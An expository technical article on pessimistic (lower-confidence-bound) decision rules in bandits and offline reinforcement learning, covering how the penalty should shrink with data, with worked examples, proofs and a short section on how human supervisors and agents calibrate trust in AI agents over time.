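# How a learning agent's pessimism should shrink as its experience grows

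## What pessimism is and why it should shrink with experience

A pessimistic agent values an action by a low but plausible estimate of its return instead of the average estimate. The difference between the two estimates is called the penalty. It is large for an action the agent has hardly tried and small for one it knows well, so the agent prefers the more familiar of two actions with the same average return so far. Because the penalty accounts for what the agent doesn't know, it should shrink as the agent learns more. How quickly it may shrink depends on where the data come from and how much harm a mistake would do.

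### Agents, policies and values

An agent observes its situation, called the state, picks an action and receives a reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the examples of a robot that reads its sensors and chooses a motor command, and a medical system that reads a patient's vital signs and chooses a treatment. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and its value is the average total reward the agent collects by following it. The value of an action is the average total reward that follows when the agent takes that action now and keeps to its policy afterwards.

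A Markov decision process (MDP) describes all this with a list of states, a list of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and the rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action. An MDP with a single state is a bandit, named after the slot machine. Each action, or "arm", pays a random reward around a fixed but unknown mean, and pulling one arm doesn't affect the others. A bandit is enough for most of what follows.

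Agents also differ in how they get their data. An online agent acts, sees the result and adjusts, so it can fill a gap in its knowledge by trying something. An offline agent has to learn a policy without trying anything, using a fixed dataset that another policy (the logging policy) produced. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, argue that most real problems are offline, since experiments in the real environment are often unsafe, illegal or expensive. They give treatment in intensive care as an example.

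The offline agent's estimates err in both directions, so if it simply takes the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one it has overestimated. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows that, to guarantee a nearly optimal choice, an agent that chooses this way may need a dataset that is informative about every policy, even the bad ones, because any of them might look good by chance. The paper's remedy, the pessimism principle, is to choose the policy that does best in the worst world still possible given the data.

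### Acting on the low end of a range

In a bandit problem, the agent computes a range for each arm that contains the arm's true mean reward with a stated probability. The bottom of the range is the lower confidence bound (LCB) and the top is the upper confidence bound (UCB). A pessimistic agent picks the arm with the highest LCB.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, illustrate the difference with three arms. An agent that goes by averages chooses an arm with few samples and an inflated estimate, and loses heavily. A pessimistic agent chooses a different arm that is slightly worse than the best. As long as each arm's true value lies within its range, the pessimistic agent falls short of the best arm by at most the amount it undervalued that arm, regardless of its errors about the others. This bound is weak while the penalty on the best arm is large,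 which is one reason the penalty should shrink.

Optimism does the opposite and picks the arm with the highest upper bound, which gives unfamiliar arms a bonus. The agent may find a good arm this way, and if the arm is bad, the new data lower its upper bound and the agent moves on. This is a sensible way to explore if there is enough time left to use what the agent learns. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) describes an agent with one round to play and good data on every arm except one; an optimistic agent uses that round on the unknown arm.

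In both rules, the penalty or bonus depends on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, and not on randomness itself. A bet on a fair coin is still random after a million tosses, but by then the agent knows its mean payoff, so the penalty is almost zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a safe action is known to pay 0.50 on average. A new action has averaged 0.60 over n trials, with each reward between 0 and 1. For a pessimist who wants to be right about the low end at least 95% of the time, a standard penalty is

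√(ln 20 / 2n).

The 20 is one divided by the 5% chance of error. Sentenac and colleagues use the same expression but also multiply in the number of arms, because with more unknown arms, it is more likely that one will look good by luck. The n is under a square root because chance errors in an average shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so making the penalty ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data.

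| Trials of the new action (n) | Penalty | Low end | High end | Pessimist's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.99 | safe action |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.72 | safe action |
| 150 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | new action, barely |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.64 | new action |

The pessimist accepts the new action from about n = 150, when the penalty has fallen to 0.10, the difference between the two averages. An agent that went by averages would take it from the start, and so would an optimist. The optimist would try it even after ten trials averaging 0.30, because the high end would still be 0.69.

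The acceptance point depends heavily on the gap. Had the new action averaged 0.55, the pessimist would have needed about 600 trials, four times as many for half the advantage. (The calculation holds for an n fixed in advance. An agent that checks after every trial gives a lucky streak many chances to push the low end over the line, and needs a somewhat larger penalty.)

### The level of pessimism and the size of the penalty

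In that example, the agent's level of pessimism, meaning how unlikely a bad case it prepares for, stayed the same. It guarded against the worst 5% of cases at both n = 10 and n = 1,000. The penalty still fell by a factor of ten, because the same level of pessimism requires a smaller penalty when the agent has more data.

The level can also change. An agent that guards against the worst 1% replaces ln 20 with ln 100 and waits until about n = 230 to accept the new action, while one that guards only against the worst 20% accepts it at about n = 80. "Decaying pessimism" can therefore mean either that the penalty shrinks at a fixed level or that the agent relaxes the level itself, and so tolerates a larger chance of being wrong on the same evidence. The first follows from the evidence and needs little further defence. More data alone do not justify the second, though it may be reasonable when,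 for instance, mistakes have become less harmful or the agent has more time to recover from them.

*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (Guo, 2026) simulates an agent with a fixed pessimism setting. The agent scores each action by its estimated value minus 0.75 standard deviations of its remaining uncertainty. If that uncertainty followed a bell curve, the true value would fall below the score about 23% of the time, so the pessimism is mild. The gain from pessimism fell from 0.053 with 30 observations per task to 0.004 with 170, although the 0.75 multiplier stayed the same. Guo warns that the score is a decision rule, and that calling it a true lower confidence bound requires further assumptions.

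An agent that keeps its penalty constant becomes more cautious as its data grow. If the penalty in the earlier example stays at 0.10 from n = 150 onwards, then by n = 1,000 the agent is guarding against an error with a probability of about two in a billion. *SHAPO* (2026), a method for safe exploration, is designed to use a similar effect by keeping the size of its pessimistic adjustment fixed as the data grow.

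### Two ways to fail

An agent can stay cautious after the uncertainty that justified its caution is gone. If the new action really does yield 0.60 per round, the agent loses 0.10 units of reward each time it takes the safe action instead, or 1,000 units over 10,000 rounds.

Pessimism can also stop the agent from learning, which can be worse. A penalty based on n shrinks only with more data. A pessimist with ten observations of the new action picks the safe one and learns nothing about the new one, so the penalty stays at 0.39 however much time passes. Sentenac and colleagues use this trap in a proof where every arm but the best gives a fixed, certain reward, and a pessimist that passes over the best arm in the first round never picks it. The 150 trials in the example therefore have to come from somewhere else, such as an old dataset or a supervised trial. *From Static Policies to Adaptive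 Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a position paper, raises the related concern that too much conservatism in a policy trained offline may suppress the behaviours the agent will need to adapt online, though it accepts that a moderate amount may still be necessary.

The opposite failure is to reduce caution faster than the estimation error shrinks. Suppose the new action gives a reward of 1 only 45% of the time and 0 otherwise, which makes it worse than the safe one. After ten trials, its average reward will still be 0.60 or more in about a quarter of cases. After a hundred trials, that happens roughly once in 500. An agent that drops its penalty at n = 10 will therefore accept many bad actions.

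In an ordinary bandit, the agent tends to correct this mistake, because using the bad action produces the data it needs to do so. It can't correct the mistake this way if accepting an action also cuts off the feedback. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system of this sort. A language model drafts an answer to each question, and the system either sends the answer out or passes the question to a human expert, who may have a queue. The system sees a confidence signal, such as how far several drafts agree, and has to learn how often the model is right at each degree of confidence. It can learn this only from the expert's verdicts, so it gets no feedback on the answers it sends straight out.

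The algorithm computes a lower confidence bound on the model's accuracy and defers until that bound exceeds a threshold that accounts for the length of the queue. It was compared with a rule that uses the plain estimate of accuracy. After a few early successes, that estimate can be too high at some level of model confidence. The plain rule then stops deferring at that level and gets no further evidence to correct the estimate. The two were tested with the small model Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. Over 100,000 rounds, the plain rule accumulated a regret of about 2,237, against about 100 for the pessimistic algorithm, where regret is the extra loss compared with a policy that knew the true accuracies from the start.

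The growth of that regret is more informative than its size. When Saketos and colleagues lengthened the run from 10,000 to 200,000 rounds, the plain rule's regret rose about twentyfold, in proportion to the run's length, as one would expect from a mistake that is never corrected. The pessimistic rule's regret little more than doubled.

Pessimism helped learning in this system because the cautious choice, asking the expert, also produces information. In the bandit, pessimism stopped learning altogether because pulling the safe arm reveals nothing about the other arm. A designer who wants caution to fade at the right time has to know which situation the agent is in, since in the bandit the agent may never get the evidence that would end its caution.

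### Agents that earn autonomy

People who supervise AI agents face a similar choice. They have to decide, based on an agent's record of successful tasks, when to stop checking each step. Checking plays the role of the penalty. It takes time, and it is most useful when the record is short.

Supervisors relax with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. People seem to approve less in advance and step in more during the work, so the kind of oversight changes as much as the amount. Anthropic adds that some of the shift may come from users replacing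 a default setting they disliked. The figures also don't show whether trust grew at the right rate.

Agents now have to make such judgements about each other too. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, put copies of a language model in an escape game with a scripted teammate. Checking the teammate's part of the password costs a coin, and acting on a wrong part can be fatal. When the teammate was always right, four of the six models tested checked about 60–85% less than versions of themselves with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made 1.3 checks a game instead of 4.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed, making 5.7 instead of 6.2. It then lost every scenario in which the teammate sometimes failed, and 99% of its deaths came from the game's penalty for indecision, not from misplaced trust. The game punishes delay by design, so this result would not carry over to work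 where waiting does little harm.

Hedwig (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) is a coding agent with a classifier that learns from a developer's approvals and denials when to ask for permission. After five approvals on a utility file, it scrutinizes later changes there less, and after three denials on an interface file, it scrutinizes changes there more. In a small test with 11 write operations and simulated developers, Hedwig asked permission at all four points where a cautious developer would have wanted it. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked at two of them. With a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions. Shukla and colleagues accept these extra questions deliberately, keeping the first reading of a file and structural changes to an interface subject to oversight however good the record is.

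## Penalties based on counts in offline reinforcement learning

The penalty √(ln 20 / 2n) in the earlier worked example comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that bounds how far the average of n independent observations is likely to be from the true mean. For an offline agent, n is the number of times an action appears in the dataset. With many states, the agent needs a separate count n(s,a) for each action in each state.

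### Where the square root comes from

Suppose an action's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have true mean μ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average of n rewards exceeds μ by ε or more.

To prove it, take the total amount by which the n rewards exceed their mean, multiply it by some positive number λ, and exponentiate. The result is a positive random quantity, and by Markov's inequality such a quantity is rarely many times larger than its own average. Because the rewards are independent, that average is a product of n factors, one per reward. Because each reward lies between 0 and 1, no factor can exceed exp(λ²/8). Together these facts give

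P(average ≥ μ + ε) ≤ exp(nλ²/8 − nλε).

This holds for every positive λ. The choice λ = 4ε makes the right-hand side smallest and leaves exp(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ, the chance of error the agent will accept, and solving for ε gives

penalty = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

The square root comes from the ε² in the exponent. The chance of error, δ, appears only inside a logarithm, so cutting it from 5% to 0.05% raises the penalty by only about 60%.

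The same arithmetic applies to an agent with many actions. For all K of its ranges to hold at once, each can be allowed a δ/K chance of error, so the penalty with a hundred actions is also about 60% larger than with one. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses √(ln(2K/δ) / 2n), where the 2 in 2K makes the range hold on both sides. An action that never appears in the dataset gets a penalty of 1, the full range of the reward.

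### The winner's overestimation

The wider margin matters because an agent that takes the action with the highest average tends to pick one it has overestimated.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, isolate this effect with a bandit in which every action is worth exactly 0 and rewards vary around that with a standard deviation of 1. After n observations of each action, the K averages are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n, and the agent expects to earn the largest of them. On average that maximum is at most

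√(2 ln K / n),

and it gets close to this when K is large. With 25 observations per action, the winner's average is too high by about 0.31 for ten actions, 0.50 for a hundred and 0.65 for a thousand. More data per action reduce the error at the usual square-root rate, while more actions push it up slowly.

Since every action in that bandit is worth the same, the mistake does no harm. It becomes harmful when the counts are uneven. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two arms whose true means are 1 and 0. The dataset has one observation of the bad arm, and the rest are of the good arm. That single observation is above 1 about 16% of the time, so an agent that chooses the arm with the higher average picks the bad arm in roughly 16% of large datasets, and adding a million observations of the good arm doesn't help.

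With their penalty and δ = 5%, the bad arm's single observation is penalized by about 3.2. That observation would have to exceed 4.2 for the bad arm to be chosen, which happens in about one in 70,000 datasets.

The proof that the penalty works is short. Write a* for the best action and b(a*) for its penalty, and suppose every true mean lies within its range. Then:

- the true value of a* is at most its average plus b(a*), which equals its LCB plus 2b(a*);
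- the LCB of a* is at most the LCB of the chosen action, because the agent chose the highest;
- the LCB of the chosen action is at most that action's true value.

So the agent loses at most 2b(a*), whatever its penalties on the other actions.

Buckman and colleagues prove a more general bound that explains the asymmetry. It applies to any agent that maximizes an estimate instead of the true value, and it is the sum of two terms. The first is small if there is at least one good option that the agent doesn't undervalue by much. The second is the largest overestimate among all the options. A single large overestimate can therefore lead to a bad choice, while underestimates do little harm as long as the agent estimates one good option accurately enough.

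They also argue that real tasks are close to the bad case, because good policies are rare, bad ones are common, and collecting data is expensive, so little is known about most policies.

The analysis multiplies the penalty by a factor α, which ranges from 0 (no pessimism) to 1 (the full penalty). Raising α increases the loss from uncertainty about the good policy, which scales with 1 + α, and shrinks the overestimation term, which scales with 1 − α. The best α generally lies between 0 and 1, so the full Hoeffding penalty is safe but often not the best choice.

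### Pessimistic value iteration

In an MDP, the agent makes a sequence of decisions, and an action's value depends on the states it leads to. Counting whole sequences of actions would be impractical, because twenty choices between two actions give about a million sequences, and hardly any of them would appear twice in a dataset. Counting each state-action pair avoids this problem, because many sequences pass through the same state.

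The standard method, value iteration, works backwards. It starts from the last step, where only the immediate reward matters, and uses the values found there to compute those one step earlier. The pessimistic version by Jin and colleagues adds one subtraction. At each step, for every state and action, the agent

1. estimates from the data the average reward plus the average value of the next state;
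2. subtracts a penalty that depends on how often the data contain that state and action;
3. cuts the result off at zero and at the largest total still attainable;
4. picks the action with the highest result in each state, and passes that result back as the state's value.

For example, a trip might have two steps and a single reward, between 0 and 1, at the end. From the start, a main road leads to A and a shortcut leads to B. There is one way to finish from A and two from B. That makes five combinations of state and action, so with δ = 5% the penalty is √(ln(200) / (2n)).

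| State and action | Count | Estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, finish | 400 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| B, finish by X | 10 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| B, finish by Y | 6 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Start, main road | 400 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Start, shortcut | 16 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0 |

An agent that relied on averages alone would take the shortcut and expect to earn 0.80. The pessimistic agent takes the main road. It subtracts a penalty at both steps because it is unsure what it will earn at A and whether the main road always leads there. The penalty at a later step therefore also lowers the estimated value of every earlier step that leads to it.

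The loss of this method, measured against the best policy, is at most

2 × (the sum of the penalties that the best policy would meet along its path, on average).

If the main road is truly best, this comes to about 0.33. If the best plan is the shortcut followed by X, it comes to about 1.84, which is no guarantee because the most anyone can lose on this trip is 1. More data on the main road would not change the 1.84.

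The bound does not include the learned policy's own path, even though that is the path the agent will actually take. Jin and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss into parts. They compare each pessimistic estimate with a correct one-step calculation, which uses the true rewards and transitions but keeps the agent's own values for the next states. If the penalties are large enough, the estimate never exceeds the correct figure and falls short of it by at most twice the penalty. The loss equals the total shortfall along the best policy's path, minus the total shortfall along the learned policy's path, plus a term that greedy choice keeps at or below zero. Since shortfalls are never negative, the subtracted part can only reduce the loss, so the bound needs only the shortfall along the best policy's path.

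Without the penalty, the second part could have either sign. The agent would also tend to choose paths whose value it had overestimated, because the same data produced both the errors and the choice. Jin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly here. It assumes the quantity being averaged was fixed before the data came in, but the values of the next states are estimated from that same data. Rashidinejad and colleagues deal with this by splitting the data and using a fresh batch for each round of the calculation. They say the split helps the proof and isn't needed in practice.

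### Coverage of one policy

The bound depends on how well the dataset covers what the best policy does. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this coverage with the single-policy concentrability coefficient, C*. Each state-action pair has a ratio, which is the share of time the best policy spends on that pair divided by the pair's share of the dataset, and C* is the largest of these ratios. If the best policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 2% of the data, C* is at least 5. If the best policy produced the data, C* is 1.

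In a bandit, C* is one divided by the best arm's share of the data, so a dataset of N observations contains about N/C* observations of that arm. The pessimistic agent's loss then falls roughly as √(C*/N). The agent doesn't need to know C*, because the counts already reflect it. For an MDP with S states, the rate is √(S·C*/N), multiplied by a factor for how far ahead the agent has to plan.

This requirement is mild compared with the alternatives. Yin and colleagues rank assumptions about offline data. The strongest is that the dataset contains every action in every state that any policy could reach. Single-policy coverage, which they describe as arguably the weakest workable assumption, requires only the states and actions that one optimal policy uses. But if C* is infinite, the best policy does something that never appears in the data, and Steier notes that consistent improvement is then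 impossible without further assumptions.

Rashidinejad and colleagues' argument works for any comparison policy the data cover, not just the best possible one. An agent learning from a dataset of decent but imperfect decisions can therefore do about as well as the best policy that dataset covers.

Rashidinejad and colleagues also found a case where counting alone works better than the confidence bound. If the best arm makes up two thirds of the data, an agent can ignore the rewards and pick the arm that appears most often. With 200 observations, the chance that this is the wrong arm is below one in 100,000, and it shrinks exponentially with more data, much faster than the error bound guaranteed for the pessimist. If the best arm makes up less than half the data, this method can fail completely. They prove that no single setting of the penalty is optimal in both cases. A huge penalty makes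 the pessimist pick the most common arm, while a tiny one makes it pick the arm with the highest average reward.

Copying the most common choice loses its advantage once there are two or more states. The most common choice can then be wrong in some states, however much data the agent has, while the pessimistic rule is close to optimal for every value of C*.

### Penalties that use the variance

Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. It therefore gives the same penalty to an action whose reward is randomly 0 or 1 as to one whose reward is nearly constant, although the second action's average reward is much easier to estimate.

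Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well. Chen and colleagues give a version that an agent can compute from data alone, since it uses the observed variance v in place of the true one. For a single action it is

√(2 v ln(4/δ) / (n − 1)) + 7 ln(4/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The first term falls in proportion to 1/√n and is small when the rewards vary little. The second falls in proportion to 1/n and doesn't depend on the variance. The second term is needed because a small sample can understate the variance. For example, an action that fails 1% of the time shows no failures in about 60% of samples of 50, so the observed variance in those samples is zero. Without the second term, the agent would treat 50 successes in 50 trials as proof that the action never fails.

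The table compares the two penalties at δ = 5% with rewards of 0 or 1, for an action that succeeds in 99% of trials and for one that succeeds in half.

| n | Hoeffding, either action | Bernstein, 99% success | Bernstein, 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.252 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.020 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0010 | 0.0048 |

For the reliable action, the two penalties are about equal at n = 100, and by n = 10,000 Bernstein's is less than a third of Hoeffding's. For the fair coin, Bernstein's is always slightly larger. The choice of penalty can determine whether the agent gives an action any value. If an action gives a reward of 1 in only 1% of trials, after 10,000 trials Hoeffding's penalty of 0.014 is larger than the action's average of 0.010, so the agent values the action at zero. With Bernstein's penalty, it values the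 action at about 0.006.

In an MDP, the advantage of Bernstein's penalty over Hoeffding's grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task has H steps, each with a reward of at most 1. Hoeffding's penalty is large enough to cover a next state whose value varies over a range of about H at every step. But the variances of the separate steps add up to the variance of the total reward, which can't exceed about H², so at most steps the value must vary far less than Hoeffding's penalty allows for. The penalties add up to a total proportional to H² under Hoeffding and H^1.5 under Bernstein, so using Bernstein's reduces the data needed by a factor of about H.

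Rashidinejad and colleagues had used a Hoeffding penalty, and the amount of data their method needed exceeded the theoretical minimum by the square of the planning horizon. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead, that is a factor of 10,000. They predicted that a Bernstein penalty, along with a technique for reducing variance, would close the gap. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that a method with a Bernstein-style penalty does reach the minimum, up to logarithmic factors. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the result, reaching a loss of ε takes on the order of

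S·C* / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

observations, where 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks and C* is a slightly refined version of the coefficient above. The number of states S appears only once, although a full table of transition probabilities has an entry for every pair of states. The agent can therefore choose well with far too little data to estimate that table accurately. It only needs the averages that its decisions depend on.

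### Pessimism and optimism on a fixed dataset

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) challenge the impression these guarantees give that pessimism is the only sensible rule for offline data. They study a bandit in which the agent makes a single choice based on a fixed dataset. Each rule scores arm i by its average reward plus α/√n_i, where n_i is the number of times the arm appears in the dataset. A rule is pessimistic if α is negative, uses only the average if α is zero, and is optimistic if α is positive.

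For fixed counts and the worst possible set of true means, all three rules are optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Each rule's loss is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations of the least-observed arm. No rule can do much better, because in the worst case that arm matters. If it could be either the best arm or a bad one, and the data don't show which, every rule will be wrong in one of the two cases.

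The rules do behave differently on particular problems. The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good arm has plenty of data, while the optimistic rule does well if all the arms worse than some good arm have plenty of data, because then it can rule them out. Xiao and colleagues simulated both situations with 100 arms. The pessimistic rule did better when the logging policy played the best arm, or the tenth best, most of the time. The optimistic rule did better when the logging policy rarely played the top arms and spread its choices over the rest.

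They then ask whether one rule could do nearly as well on every problem as the best reasonable rule for that problem. No rule can do this on a fixed dataset, although online bandit algorithms can achieve something like it in the long run. For any rule, there is a problem on which its loss is arbitrarily many times larger than that of another rule that is also optimal in the worst case.

Pessimism does best only after Xiao and colleagues change the criterion again. They divide the loss on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best arm's value if one knew which arm was best. By this measure the pessimist is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the other two rules can do arbitrarily badly. This is expected from the bound of 2b(a*), since the pessimist's loss is small whenever the best arm is easy to estimate. But the criterion is close to circular, because it discounts losses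 when the best arm has little data, which is when the optimist has the advantage. Xiao and colleagues present the result as a characterization of pessimism, and they say it favours pessimism when the data contain enough information about the best choice.

This doesn't contradict Rashidinejad and colleagues, who also prove that pessimism is optimal in the worst case. They fix the coverage of the best arm and take the worst case over everything else, whereas Xiao and colleagues fix the counts and allow the best arm to be the rarest. The disagreement is about what a dataset's designer or user should believe about the logging policy. Doctors' treatment records probably contain many examples of good treatments, which favours pessimism. Records from a policy that avoided an action for some unrelated reason, such as its price, are much weaker evidence of whether the action is good.

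Pessimism also has a greater advantage when there are more options. With two arms, the pessimist and the optimist each won half the time in the simulations, but as the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which the pessimist did best approached 100%. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison of their bounds for the two rules, the optimist can do better only if the well-observed arms are exactly the worst ones. If five of ten arms are chosen at random to be well observed, the chance of this is 1 in 252. An MDP usually has far more policies than a bandit has arms, so an agent that ignores uncertainty has far more chances to mistake a poor policy for a good one.

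The measure of loss also assumes that missing a gain of 0.2 is as bad as choosing something 0.2 worse than the alternative. A hospital deciding whether to replace a treatment that works would not usually see these as equal, which is a reason for pessimism that Xiao and colleagues' analysis does not include.

This result largely leaves open how fast a penalty should shrink. Any α within the confidence range passes the worst-case test, even if α differs between arms. The test therefore limits how large the penalty can be but allows it to be zero. Any argument for a minimum penalty, or for a limit on how fast it shrinks, needs another basis, such as an assumption about coverage or about the severity of mistakes.

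### When states never repeat

Everything so far assumes that the agent sees the same state many times. A robot's camera never produces the same image twice, so n(s,a) would be 0 or 1 for almost every state-action pair, and a penalty based on that count would never shrink.

One answer is to describe each state and action by a short list of numbers, called features, and to assume that rewards and transitions are linear in them. Jin and colleagues write φ for the list of features of a state and action and use the penalty

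β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where β sets the overall size and Λ is a matrix that adds up φφᵀ over the dataset, plus the identity matrix. Λ records how much data there are in each direction of feature space. If every state and action has a feature of its own, Λ simply contains the counts plus one, and the penalty becomes β/√(n + 1). The ordinary count is thus a special case.

Suppose there are two features, and the data contain 100 examples with features (1, 0) and 4 with features (0, 1). Their penalties are 0.10β and 0.45β. An action with features (0.6, 0.8) has never occurred, but the agent can use the data from these related examples, so the action's penalty is 0.36β, about what six or seven observations of that action alone would give. Most of this penalty comes from the second feature, for which there is little data.

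If the dataset covers the best policy's features well, the loss again falls with the square root of the number of recorded episodes. But this guarantee depends on the linear assumption. Steier warns that applying such bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network can produce misleading confidence. The penalty can shrink as episodes accumulate even if the error from a wrong model does not.

A second answer is to group similar states and count visits to each group, which gives a pseudo-count. *#Exploration* (2016) did this for online agents, turning each state into a short code and counting how often each code occurred. It used the counts to give the agents a bonus for reaching rare states. *Hashing over Predicted Future Frames for Informed Exploration of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes one way to compute the code. A neural network learns to compress images into a list of features.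 The method then projects the features onto several directions and keeps only the sign of each result, which gives a string of binary digits. A table stores the count for each string.

The length of the string controls how quickly the count grows. With 16 digits there are about 65,000 codes, so a dataset of a million states has about 15 states per code if they are evenly spread. With 32 digits there are over four billion codes, and almost every count is 0 or 1 again. If the code is too short, it merges states that differ in ways that matter, and the penalty falls although the agent has learned nothing about some of them. *#Exploration* found that a good code needs the right coarseness and must encode the information relevant to the task. An online agent with a poor code mostly wastes exploration, but an offline agent can't correct the mistake by acting.

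Offline methods subtract a count-based term instead of adding one. Kim and Oh's count-MORL (2023) brought counts into model-based offline learning, where the agent learns a simulator from the data and then trains its policy partly on simulated experience. Count-MORL uses the counts to penalize rare states and actions, for which the simulator is least reliable. *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) called count-MORL the state of the art among model-based methods at the time, and introduced its own pseudo-count for continuous problems.

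A more recent successor, *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learns the groups with several codebooks, each a list of typical patterns. It matches a state-action pair to one pattern in each codebook, and the sequence of matches is the pair's code. The penalty is smaller for sequences that appear more often in the data. Several small codebooks can distinguish many more cases than one list of the same total length, because their entries combine. The number of groups must still suit the size of the dataset, as with the binary codes.

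Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) avoid counting in *CROP*, arguing that counters and similar additions make a model more complicated, slower and less stable. Their method trains the agent's reward predictor to match the rewards in the data while also lowering its predictions for random actions. Matching the data counteracts this lowering for common actions but hardly does so for rare ones, so rare actions end up with low predicted rewards.

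The resulting penalty is proportional to β/π(a|s), where β is a fixed setting and π(a|s) is how often the logging policy chose the action in that state. Because π(a|s) is a proportion rather than a count, ten times as much data from the same policy does not change the penalty. Unless someone lowers β, the agent becomes increasingly overcautious as its data grow, as it would with any constant penalty.

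The same problem affects methods that penalize a policy for differing from the logging policy. Buckman and colleagues show that these methods are a special case of penalizing uncertainty, with a very crude measure of uncertainty, and that they may fail to find the best policy even with unlimited data.

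## How fast the penalty may safely fall

The Hoeffding penalty falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. If it fell as 1/n, halving it would take only twice as much. The best-known result on the danger of a faster rate is about an optimistic agent's bonus. In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng (2009) proved that if the bonus falls any faster than 1/√n, the agent may settle on the wrong action and never leave it.

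### Kolter and Ng's theorem

The theorem concerns a standard called PAC-MDP. An agent meets it if, with high probability, it acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps, and that limit grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. An earlier algorithm, MBIE-EB, meets the standard with a bonus of β/√n, where β is a constant. Kolter and Ng show that for every β and every p greater than 1/2, there is an MDP on which an agent whose bonus is at most β/n^p will, with probability above 0.15, stay worse than optimal by more than some fixed amount for an unbounded number of steps.

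The proof needs only a bandit with two arms. The first pays 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and the agent has to learn this. The second always pays an amount slightly below 3/4. The agent already knows that amount, so this arm gets no bonus. At each round the agent pulls the arm with the higher sum of average and bonus. With β = 1 and p = 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. After n pulls, the random arm's average has a standard deviation of about 0.43/√n.
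2. At any n, the average is at least one standard deviation too low in about 16% of cases. (Kolter and Ng use Slud's inequality, which gives a lower limit on the chance of such a shortfall.)
3. At n = 22, one standard deviation is 0.092, which is more than twice the bonus of 0.045.
4. In those 16% of cases, the average plus the bonus is therefore still more than 0.045 below 3/4. If the fixed arm pays only 0.045 less than 3/4, the agent now prefers it.

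The agent then never pulls the random arm again. The arm's count stays fixed, so its average and bonus never change, and the agent loses 0.045 in every later round. The same happens to an agent that stopped pulling the random arm before the 22nd pull.

If p is 1/2, the third step fails because the bonus and the standard deviation shrink at the same rate. A large enough β then keeps the bonus larger at any given n.

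A larger β also makes the failure milder when p = 1. The gap between the arms in the proof is 3/(64β), and the agent reaches the danger point after about 64β²/3 pulls. With β = 10, the agent loses about 0.005 per round, starting after about 2,100 pulls. Kolter and Ng call their setting fairly extreme and note that the loss is small even in the worst case. The theorem shows that a small loss can go on forever, which matters most to an agent that will act for a very long time.

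### The same argument for a penalty

An optimistic agent can go wrong when its estimate for a good arm plus the bonus falls below the arm's true value, and a pessimistic agent can go wrong when its estimate for a bad arm minus the penalty rises above that arm's true value. Sample averages are too high about as often as they are too low, so the same argument applies with the signs reversed.

Suppose that after n observations the penalty is c/n and the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The lower bound, which is the average minus the penalty, is too high whenever the average exceeds the true mean by more than c/n, or c/(σ√n) standard deviations. This threshold shrinks to zero as n grows, so the chance of a false lower bound rises towards one half. With a penalty of c/√n, the threshold is c/σ standard deviations at every n, so the chance stays at the level the designer chose.

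In the earlier example, a safe action gives a reward of 0.50 and a new one has averaged 0.60. Suppose a designer chooses a penalty of 3.87/n, which equals the standard penalty at n = 10. The table compares the two penalties for an action whose rewards are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The last two columns use the bell-curve approximation.

| n | Standard penalty | 1/n penalty | Standard low end too high | 1/n low end too high |
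|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 39 | 0.196 | 0.099 | 0.7% | 11% |
| 150 | 0.100 | 0.026 | 0.7% | 26% |
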